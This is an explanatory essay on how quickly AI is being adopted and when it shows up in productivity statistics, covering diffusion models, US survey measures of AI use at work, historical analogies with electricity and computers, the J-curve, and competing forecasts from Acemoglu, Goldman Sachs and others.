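AI companies now measure the gap between test results and real work using tasks from their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finished, without human help, the tasks the company's researchers gave them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

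These are real assignments, which makes them better evidence about work than a benchmark. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone. The figures exaggerate the improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they began assigning harder ones. Researchers also had no reason to assign tasks they expected the agents to fail, so success across all their work would probably be lower. The selection in METR's second experiment ran the opposite way, because developers held back the tasks that AI was best at.

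Asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a researcher who is indifferent between losing those staff and losing the agents believes that agents multiply each person's output by at least 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR's respondents gave for the value of their work, though both figures are self-reported.

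The agents' success still varies greatly with the task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If the slowest step limits a project's speed, a project that needs both kinds of work could speed up considerably if agents got better at writing this code, but would gain little if they only got better at monitoring.

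## How quickly adoption follows

OpenAI's researchers can try a new model as soon as their colleagues have trained it. Everyone else starts later, and at different times. The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped diffusion curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again once few are left to adopt it.

The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve:

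**A(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))**

Here A(t) is the share who have adopted by year t, and K is the ceiling, the share who will ever adopt. The midpoint m is the year adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is. At r = 0.5, the number of users grows by about 65% a year early on. Adoption takes about 4.4 ÷ r years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land that farmers in each US state planted with the new hybrid seed. In Iowa the growth rate was about 1 a year, so the share rose from 10% to 90% in a little over four years. In Alabama the rate was about half that, and the rise began roughly a decade later.

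Griliches explained the two differences separately. Breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each region, and they started where they could sell the most seed, so some farmers had nothing suitable to buy for years. Once suitable seed was available, farmers switched faster where it was more profitable. Measuring adoption from the invention of hybrid corn would count the wait for suitable seed as part of the time farmers took to adopt it.

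In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model that also explains where the first users come from:

**rate at which remaining non-users adopt = p + q × F**

F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted. The coefficient of innovation, p, reflects adoption that doesn't depend on what others do, perhaps prompted by advertising or news. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of existing users. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.4, non-users adopt at a rate of 3% a year at the start and 23% a year when F reaches 0.5. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve. A famous AI milestone could raise p for a while by prompting people to try the product, but q depends on what they tell others after using it.

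### Where Amara's pattern comes from

An S-curve can produce Amara's law even if the forecaster is right about where a technology will end up. Suppose everyone will eventually adopt a technology, with a midpoint at year 10 and a growth rate of 0.5. A forecaster correctly expects nearly universal adoption by year 20, but assumes that adoption will rise in a straight line until then. The last column shows a technology that is adopted faster, with a midpoint at year 3 and a growth rate of 1.

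| Year | Straight-line forecast | Slow technology | Fast technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2% | 27% |
| 5 | 25% | 8% | 88% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | over 99% |
| 15 | 75% | 92% | over 99% |

For the slow technology, the forecast is more than five times too high in year 2 and about three times too high in year 5. It is right in year 10 and too low in year 15, as Amara described. For the fast technology, the same forecast is too low from the beginning. So whether Amara's law holds depends on how quickly a technology spreads compared with what the forecaster expected.

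The error also depends on how people extrapolate. Suppose someone in year 5 sees the slow technology at 8% adoption, growing by 65% a year, and assumes that growth rate will continue. Their forecast will be close for a year or two, but for year 10 it will be over 90%, when the actual figure is 50%. This is the reverse of Amara's pattern. American television manufacturers made roughly this mistake in the 1960s, when they expected sales of colour sets to keep climbing and built factories to match. Bass used his model to predict a peak in 1968, and sales did turn down.

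A low ceiling on adoption also changes the result. If only 10% of possible users will ever want the slow technology, the straight-line forecast is too high in every year, so there is no long-run underestimate.

### Adoption lags since the nineteenth century

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimates how long 166 countries took to begin using 15 new technologies between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags have shortened, from more than a century for steam and motor ships to less than two decades for personal computers and mobile phones.

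The cut-off date could explain part of the decline in adoption lags. With data ending in 2003, nobody could observe a lag of more than 20 years for a technology invented in 1983, and countries that had not yet adopted it would be missing from the average. This probably doesn't explain most of the decline, since computers and mobile phones had reached most of the world by then.

A shorter lag means only that people in a country start using a technology sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. The first use of a technology can therefore be a poor guide to its effects.

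Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code, spread quickly by historical standards. Bick, Blandin and Deming, economists who survey US adults every quarter, found that it had reached workplaces as fast as the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Including use at home, it had spread faster than the computer or the internet. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) documented large differences in AI adoption between the US and Europe. Part of the difference comes from the kinds of workers and firms in each country, but adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

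### How many people and firms use AI

Published figures for AI use at work in the United States range from about 2% to 78%, depending on what the researchers counted. Several come from the quarterly survey. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports the share of workers who use generative AI for their job at all. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds the share who used it in the past week and the share of working hours spent using it. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of how often workers use any kind of AI.

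The main official source on AI adoption by firms is a Census Bureau survey that goes out every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates its results. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Census survey with a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives.

| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers whose firm has adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
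| Workers who use AI at least a few times a year | Early 2026 | 50% | The Common Sense |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Spring 2026 | 45% | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who used it for work last week | Spring 2026 | 39% | FRED Blog |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Late October 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| Workers who use AI daily | Early 2026 | 13% | The Common Sense |
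| Work hours in which generative AI assisted | Spring 2026 | 6.3% | FRED Blog |
| Work hours that it saved | Spring 2026 | 2.2% | FRED Blog |

The reported rate of AI adoption depends heavily on how often someone must use AI to count as an adopter. Among the 23,717 workers Gallup surveyed, half use AI at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% every day.

The gap between firm and worker adoption rates comes partly from weighting. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of those firms used AI and no others did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% when weighted by firm and 56% when weighted by employment.

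Weighting by employment explains only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the two surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. The executives' survey, also weighted by employment, gave 78% at about the same time. The remaining 46 points must come mainly from who answered and how they understood the question. Allen suggests that senior executives may feel pressure to report using AI, while people answering the Census survey may think only of substantial use.

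Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the reported rate almost doubled. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) recalls a September 2025 chart that seemed to show large companies giving up on AI, with their rate slipping from about 14% to 12%. By October 2026 their rate was 40.7% under the broader wording. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, but their rate has risen by about ten points since February on the new question alone.

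In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI". The rate was 24.6% just before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two surveys, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many firms.

Spending records give a higher figure. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses in an index compiled by Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, were paying for AI by September 2026. Ramp's customers may not resemble other businesses, but the index also misses some AI use because it leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software.

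### Users and hours

Hours of use are a better guide to economic effects than the number of users, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user just as much as someone who works with it all day. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. Of the executives' firms, 69% used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

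In the spring 2026 survey of US workers, AI assisted with 6.3% of all work hours, or about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week. It saved 2.2% of work hours, or about 52 minutes. These averages include people who don't use AI. Among the 39.2% of workers who had used it in the past week, AI assisted with about 16% of work hours (6.3 ÷ 39.2), assuming they worked similar hours to everyone else.

The share of the typical user's work time that involves AI has barely changed since late 2024. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) put weekly users at 27% of workers at that time, when AI assisted with 4.1% of all work hours, or about 15% of the typical user's time. Most of the growth in hours has therefore come from new users. Earlier users may still have come to use AI more, if new users used it less and lowered the average.

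ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, about three and a half years before that spring survey. A forecaster who expected adoption to rise in a straight line to 100% over 20 years would have predicted 17.5% by then. That is far below the 45% of workers who used generative AI, but almost three times the actual share of hours. The forecast therefore fits the first half of Amara's law only when adoption is measured by hours. Whether the second half will also hold for hours depends on the highest share they can reach, which nobody knows.

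### The dispute over diffusion speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should expect wide but light use. After a model improves, people have to build products with it, learn what it is good for and change how their organisations work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the pace of these changes depends much more on people and institutions than on the model, and they still held this view in November 2026.

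They expect the slowest spread where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples is a program that the health-records company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators have good reason to demand long trials, and a better model doesn't shorten the wait for patients' outcomes.

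Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer in any way that matters. A household had to spend a lot of money on a computer, while anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. They noted that, by an early estimate, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

Newer data on individual tasks partly support them. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. Use is especially low where workers handle sensitive records or errors have serious consequences. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, compared with the 61% predicted by a common method of estimating exposure to it. AI use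 for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance was also well below predictions.

However, high stakes don't keep a whole industry from using AI. A hospital can use AI for billing or correspondence long before it lets AI choose a treatment. In the Census survey covering late September and early October 2026, Kent Applied found that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. Within the sector, outpatient providers such as doctors' offices were about twice as likely to use it as nursing homes and other residential care.

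*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that professionals in high-stakes fields were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to redesign the work. Allen mentions that early workplace surveys had found employees using AI without their managers' knowledge or approval. Such use can spread quickly, but it tends to stay informal, since an employee can't reorganise a department around a tool that the employer hasn't approved.

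People who expect fast diffusion make three further arguments. The first is that AI is delivered as software. Electric motors and tractors had to be built and shipped one at a time, but a company can give millions of existing users a better model overnight. This helps explain why so many people tried generative AI so soon. The argument applies less to robots and driverless taxis, and people still need to check the output.

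Prices have also fallen quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Cheaper models make new uses worthwhile, especially those that need a lot of computing. But if a lawyer has to spend an hour reviewing a document, reducing the cost of drafting it from a dollar to a cent barely changes the total cost.

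The third argument is that AI can help with its own installation. Coding agents can connect a model to a company's old databases, convert its records and write instructions for staff. This would be like automating the work that hybrid corn breeders did to adapt seed to each region. If adapting AI to each workplace is the main obstacle, better agents could speed up adoption a lot. They would do much less to speed up clinical trials or settle who is liable for a mistake.

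The Census figures show adoption speeding up in 2026. The share of firms using AI rose by 2.5 points between mid-November 2025 and mid-April 2026, and then by 4.8 points by early October, over a period only two weeks longer. Some acceleration is normal at this stage of an S-curve, but on a single logistic curve the growth rate r would have stayed the same. If the ceiling is 100%, r rose from about 0.4 a year in the first period to about 0.6 in the second. People who expect fast diffusion would predict this rise, though the figures cover less than a year and don't measure how much each firm uses AI.

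Time savings have not yet accelerated in the same way. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that the share of work hours saved rose from 1.4% in late 2024 to 2.16% in the first quarter of 2026, then barely changed in the second, at 2.17%. One flat quarter is weak evidence of a slowdown. The St. Louis Fed's researchers also found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, so people may use it more as they gain experience.

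### Forecasts of AI adoption

The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, which provides a long series of adoption forecasts to check. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with what firms later reported. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to expectations.

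In the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months. It grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. The relative error was large, but Goldschlag puts the share of firms using AI at 4.6% at the start of 2024, so the absolute error was about half a percentage point. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

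The early overestimate and later underestimate follow the same order as in Amara's law, but over months. Highfill and Samuels interpret the improvement as firms learning what AI was useful for, which could also explain the errors. However, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that accuracy varied greatly between industries. A firm can also correctly predict whether it will use AI without predicting how much it will use it.

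The expert panel did forecast how much AI would be used, putting it at 18% of US work hours by 2030. The median member of the public expected only 10%, according to Tetlock and Karger. The experts also gave a lower figure that they thought had a 75% chance of being exceeded, and the median of those answers was 9%.

The share of hours that were AI-assisted rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in spring 2026. The table shows four extrapolations of that trend to the end of 2030.

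| Assumption about growth | Assisted share of work hours at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| The same number of percentage points each year | 13% |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 30% | 17% |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% | 21% |
| The same percentage growth each year | 23% |

The experts' 18% is well within this range. Reaching it would take growth of about 26% a year, somewhat less than the recent 33%. The public's 10% looks too low, since even the straight-line projection passes it in late 2028. The panel's adoption forecast looks much better so far than its forecasts of benchmark scores, which AI passed years early.

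The experts may have been partly lucky. The organisers had shown them a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of the research, and the revised estimate was about twice that. An expert who expected use to grow ninefold would have answered 18% from the old figure but 37% from the new one. Experts who estimated 2030 use directly, without working from the starting figure, wouldn't have needed to change their answers.

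The trend is also uncertain. Workers report their AI use in broad brackets, such as one to four hours a day, and the published share of work hours assisted by AI is the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals that fit their answers. For late 2024, the range was 1.6% to 6.6%. Figures for smaller groups also fluctuate. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that the share in computer and mathematical occupations fell from 11.9% in spring 2025 to 9.7% at the end of the year, then rose to 15.1% by spring 2026.

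AI agents could make the measure less informative by 2030, because the survey measures how long people spend actively using AI. A programmer who spends ten minutes instructing an agent that works for six hours has ten minutes of assisted time. If more people work this way, assisted hours could stay below 18% even as AI does a much larger share of the work.

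## Why productivity figures move late

By spring 2026, AI was saving about 2.2% of US work hours, according to workers' own reports. If people had spent all of that time producing more, labour productivity (output per hour) would have been about 2% higher than without AI. Neither labour productivity nor total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more labour and more capital don't explain) shows a clear effect of AI yet. People who still expect a large effect point out that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to show up in the figures.

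### Electric motors and computers

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known version of this argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but electricity had little effect on productivity in American factories until the early 1920s.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a motor but kept the shaft, which made the factory only a little more efficient. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, dates the real gains to decades later, when firms redesigned their floor plans. With a motor on each machine, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without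 stopping the rest. But few owners would tear down a working factory to do this, so many waited until the old one wore out.

David wanted to explain a similar puzzle about computers. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth picked up about nine years later. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* reports that US output per hour grew 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, then slowed to 1.5% a year from 2005 to 2022. Nine years at 3.3% instead of 1.5% leaves output per hour about 17% higher, which is a large effect if computers caused most of it.

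The length of the lag depends on where the count starts.

| Technology | Counting from | Productivity growth rose | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in factories | Edison's first central stations, 1882 | Early 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | First commercial computer in the US, 1951 | 1996 | 45 years |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1996 | 25 years |
| Computers | IBM's personal computer, 1981 | 1996 | 15 years |
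| Computers | Solow's remark, 1987 | 1996 | 9 years |

A forecaster can use this history to support very different dates for AI's effect on productivity, depending on the starting point and the lag. A 15-year lag gives 2027 if counted from the ImageNet result of 2012, and 2037 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. A 40-year lag from ChatGPT gives 2062. Like Amara's law, the claim that AI's effect is just late can't be tested unless it includes a date by which the effect should appear.

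Slow adoption also caused much of the delay. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and didn't reach half until about 1920. Computers weren't everywhere in Solow's day either. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated in 1994 that computing equipment made up only about 2% of American businesses' capital. On this reading, the gains came fairly soon after the technology was widely used, and AI's effect is small now mainly because people use it for a small share of their work.

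### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can also lag among firms that have already adopted a technology. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain people, redesign its processes and reorganise its data. Statisticians count the hours this takes as an input, but they mostly don't count the better-organised firm that results as output, though it is an asset much like a new machine. Measured productivity therefore falls. When the new organisation starts to pay off, output rises, and statisticians credit the whole rise to productivity because they never recorded the asset. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

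Suppose a firm can produce goods worth 100 a year. For three years it spends a tenth of its effort on reorganising, so its measured output falls to 90 a year. It employs the same people and machines as before, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, although each year it has produced 10 in reorganisation as well as 90 in goods. Afterwards it produces 115 a year from the same measured inputs, which is 15% more than at the start and 28% more than during the reorganisation.

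Even the 15% overstates how much more efficient the firm has become. The firm spent 30 on reorganising over the three years. If interest and wear on that investment cost 20% a year, 6 of the extra 15 goes to covering them, and the true gain is 9. Official figures would understate the firm's progress during the dip and overstate it later.

The dip is much shallower for a whole economy because firms don't all reorganise at once. Suppose a tenth of firms reorganise each year, each takes one year, and the other numbers stay the same. National output is 99 in the first year. It is already 100.5 in the second year, because the first group is producing 115 while the next group reorganises, and it reaches 102 in the third. The national dip would last long only if a growing share of firms reorganised each year or each reorganisation took many years.

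Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software. When they included it, total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figure by the end of 2017. They inferred the size of this investment from the stock market, where investors valued firms with a lot of computing at far more than the equipment had cost. This makes it hard to use the J-curve to check forecasts about AI, because if investors expect too much of AI, share prices will rise and the estimate will include hidden investment that doesn't exist.

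During the dip in a J-curve, productivity figures look the same as they would if the technology had little effect. In both cases firms spend a lot and gain little at first. Following individual firms gives better evidence. If the J-curve is right, firms that reorganised early should fall behind similar firms at first and then overtake them, and firms that also spent on training should gain more than those that only bought the software. If AI has little effect, the early adopters will never recover what they spent.

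In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas cites work by Kristina McElheran and colleagues suggesting that the effort of integrating AI hides some of its gains. He also describes a study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024, in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. Each extra percentage point that firms spent on training added 5.9 points to the gain. This supports the idea that AI needs complementary investment, but the study found an average gain in productivity, not a dip. Much of the data predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about newer systems.

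### Two early estimates

Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs made two of the best-known early estimates of AI's effect on productivity, and the results were more than tenfold apart. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published his in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which circulated in 2024. He used a rule that holds for small improvements:

**gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving**

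Acemoglu started from a 2023 study of what language models could do, which implied that about 20% of US tasks by value were exposed to AI. Using a figure from research on computer vision, he assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those tasks within ten years. This made the share of tasks affected 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%.

Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two experiments. AI had saved about 14% of labour in customer support and 40% in professional writing, an average of 27%. Labour is a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost saving was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu considered this an upper estimate because he expected AI to do worse on tasks harder than those in the experiments.

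In March 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise US labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. Over the decade, that compounds to a gain of about 16%, close to the 17% from the computer boom. They thought AI could take over about a quarter of US work, and added the output of displaced workers who found new jobs. They made no assumption like Acemoglu's that only 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate.

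The two estimates aren't directly comparable. Labour productivity includes the effect of extra capital, which total factor productivity leaves out. Acemoglu's corresponding estimate for GDP was around 1%. His ten-year period also began immediately, while Goldman's begins once AI is in wide use, so nobody can score the Goldman forecast yet.

Both estimates are dated. Acemoglu based his estimate of cost savings on tools available by early 2023, before AI agents could finish tasks that take a person hours. The price of running a model of a given quality has since fallen enormously, so firms can probably automate more than 23% of exposed tasks at a profit. He also left out any effect of AI on scientific discovery, an omission that was easier to defend before this year's proofs. For Goldman's estimate, the biggest change is that we now have some evidence about adoption. The number of users has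 grown quickly, but they spend few hours using AI.

The table shows what Acemoglu's formula gives with other inputs. The last two rows are rough, because the formula assumes small changes.

| Tasks exposed | Share of those profitable to automate | Labour saved on each | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | About 5% |
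| 50% | 100% | 50% | About 13% |

Modest changes to the inputs would double Acemoglu's figure, but getting near Goldman's would take a large change in every input. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used a similar framework and got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The high end is almost 18 times the low end, so the formula narrows the estimate very little without good data on the inputs.

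Workers' reports of saved time give a rough check. Saving 2.2% of work hours, at the same labour share of costs, would raise total factor productivity by about 1.2%, nearly twice what Acemoglu expected over the whole decade. But 1.2% is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that people save the time they report and use it to produce something of value. The Economist article notes that some studies found people working longer with AI, or using it to produce poor work that others had to fix. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

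Later forecasts also differ widely. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Anthropic's researchers estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 in early 2026. Goldman's own analysts looked for an effect in March 2026 and found none across the economy, but did find gains of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

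### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that AI's productivity take-off was finally visible. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). If fewer workers produced the same output, each must have produced more. Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He thought the country was passing from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", but cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

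A few weeks later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that average productivity was 2.2% higher in 2025 than in 2024. A later release, reproduced in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, lowered the figure to 2.1%. Productivity grew 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, so growth was slower in the supposed take-off year than in the year before.

Brynjolfsson's figure looks better if we compare only the last quarter of each year, which gives growth of 2.8% in the first release and 2.5% in the later one. But his evidence was weakest for that quarter, because he relied on a running estimate that GDP was growing at an annual rate of 3.7%. The bureau first put growth in business output, a slightly narrower measure, at 2.6%, then revised it to 1.5%.

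Growth has continued at about the same pace since, with productivity rising 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The latest quarter was stronger, at an annual rate of 3.6%, with output up 3.7% and hours only 0.1%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures vary a lot and are often revised. The same release raised the second quarter's growth from 1.4% to 2.1%.

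US productivity growth picked up in the 2020s, but the improvement began before many people used generative AI. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has earlier causes, though it still predicts large and lasting effects eventually.

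Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes a $400 bet between Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon, which they registered on the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.2% for almost seven years, so he needs only about 1% a year from now on. He will probably win, but several of the years that put him ahead came before ChatGPT, so his forecast could be right without being much evidence of AI's effect on productivity.

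### What explains the pickup

Total factor productivity has grown much less than output per hour. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version that also removes the effect of people and machines working harder than usual. That version rose by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

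Ignoring changes in workers' skills and effort, the two measures are related as follows:

**growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + capital's share × growth in capital per hour**

Capital's share of income is roughly a third, so if businesses give workers 3% more equipment and software per hour of work, output per hour rises by about 1%, even if nobody finds a better way to do the work.

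The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) suggests that heavy investment has given people better tools but has not yet brought a broader gain in efficiency. CSIS instead emphasises falling hours, as firms that had kept more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021 then let their numbers shrink. The two accounts are partly compatible. CSIS found that total capital has been growing more slowly than before the pandemic, but capital per hour can still rise if growth in hours slows even more.

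CSIS tested its account by comparing industries and found that those that had kept the most surplus workers later cut hours growth the most. None of six measures of exposure to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. This is good evidence that AI didn't cause the early part of the pickup. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the industry data end in 2024, when AI was saving only about 1.4% of work hours.

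The near-zero figure for total factor productivity is consistent with the J-curve, since hidden investment would hold that measure down, but it is also consistent with AI having little effect. One year is also a short period for such a volatile series.

San Francisco Fed researchers used a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth to estimate whether a boom has begun. With data to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% probability of a high-growth period based on labour productivity and 21% based on total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, the signals were similarly mixed, even though a boom was under way. Economists at the time had even weaker evidence, because the model used corrected figures that were not yet available to them.

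So the absence of a clear signal today is weak evidence against a boom. It isn't evidence for one either, since productivity also jumped after the 2009 recession and then grew slowly for a decade. CSIS thinks the recent pickup in productivity looks more like 2009 than the 1990s. Output growth rose to about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000, and hours were increasing even in the quieter years from 1987 to 1995. Recently, output has grown at about its earlier pace with far fewer added hours.

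The strongest evidence that AI is raising productivity comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) found that output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17% in the whole economy. The sector has averaged 7.68% growth a year since 2010, so about six points of the rise are unusual. Information makes up something like 5% of GDP, so the extra growth would add roughly 0.3 points to national productivity growth, as much as most private-sector economists expect from AI in a year. But the sector also includes companies that sell AI and computing, so some of this growth may come from supplying AI to everyone else.

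The pattern is less clear across the rest of the economy. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries by exposure to AI and found that the most exposed had faster productivity growth, but the gap between the groups has been fairly steady. They suggest watching for it to widen. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* finds that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

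### Growth from building data centres

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it, because building data centres counts as output. Soto and his co-authors estimate that software, data centres, computers and related items contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026.

Imports offset much of AI investment's contribution to GDP. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers, of which $80 million pays for imported parts. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by only $20 million. Total AI spending is therefore a poor guide to its effect on American output. Soto and colleagues found that the net effect varied widely from quarter to quarter.

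The construction boom has also raised prices. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other inputs have become more expensive, and that these increases, along with higher software prices, have pushed up overall inflation.

Growth from construction shouldn't count in favour of Acemoglu's or Goldman's forecast, since both were about the effects of using AI. A company builds a data centre because it expects customers to pay for computing later, so the spending partly reflects the company's own forecast of AI's impact. If that forecast is too high, construction will stop and its contribution to growth will disappear. Gains from using AI would last longer, because a firm that has learned to produce more with the same staff can keep doing so.

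The effects of building equipment and using it are harder to separate in labour productivity figures. Once a data centre is running, it adds to the capital per hour worked, even if its owner can't find enough customers. A rise in labour productivity during a building boom therefore doesn't yet show that the new equipment is paying off.

### Gains that executives perceive

Baslandze's team surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at US firms in late 2025 and early 2026. The team asked how much AI had raised output per worker, and separately how it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives an implied gain in productivity.

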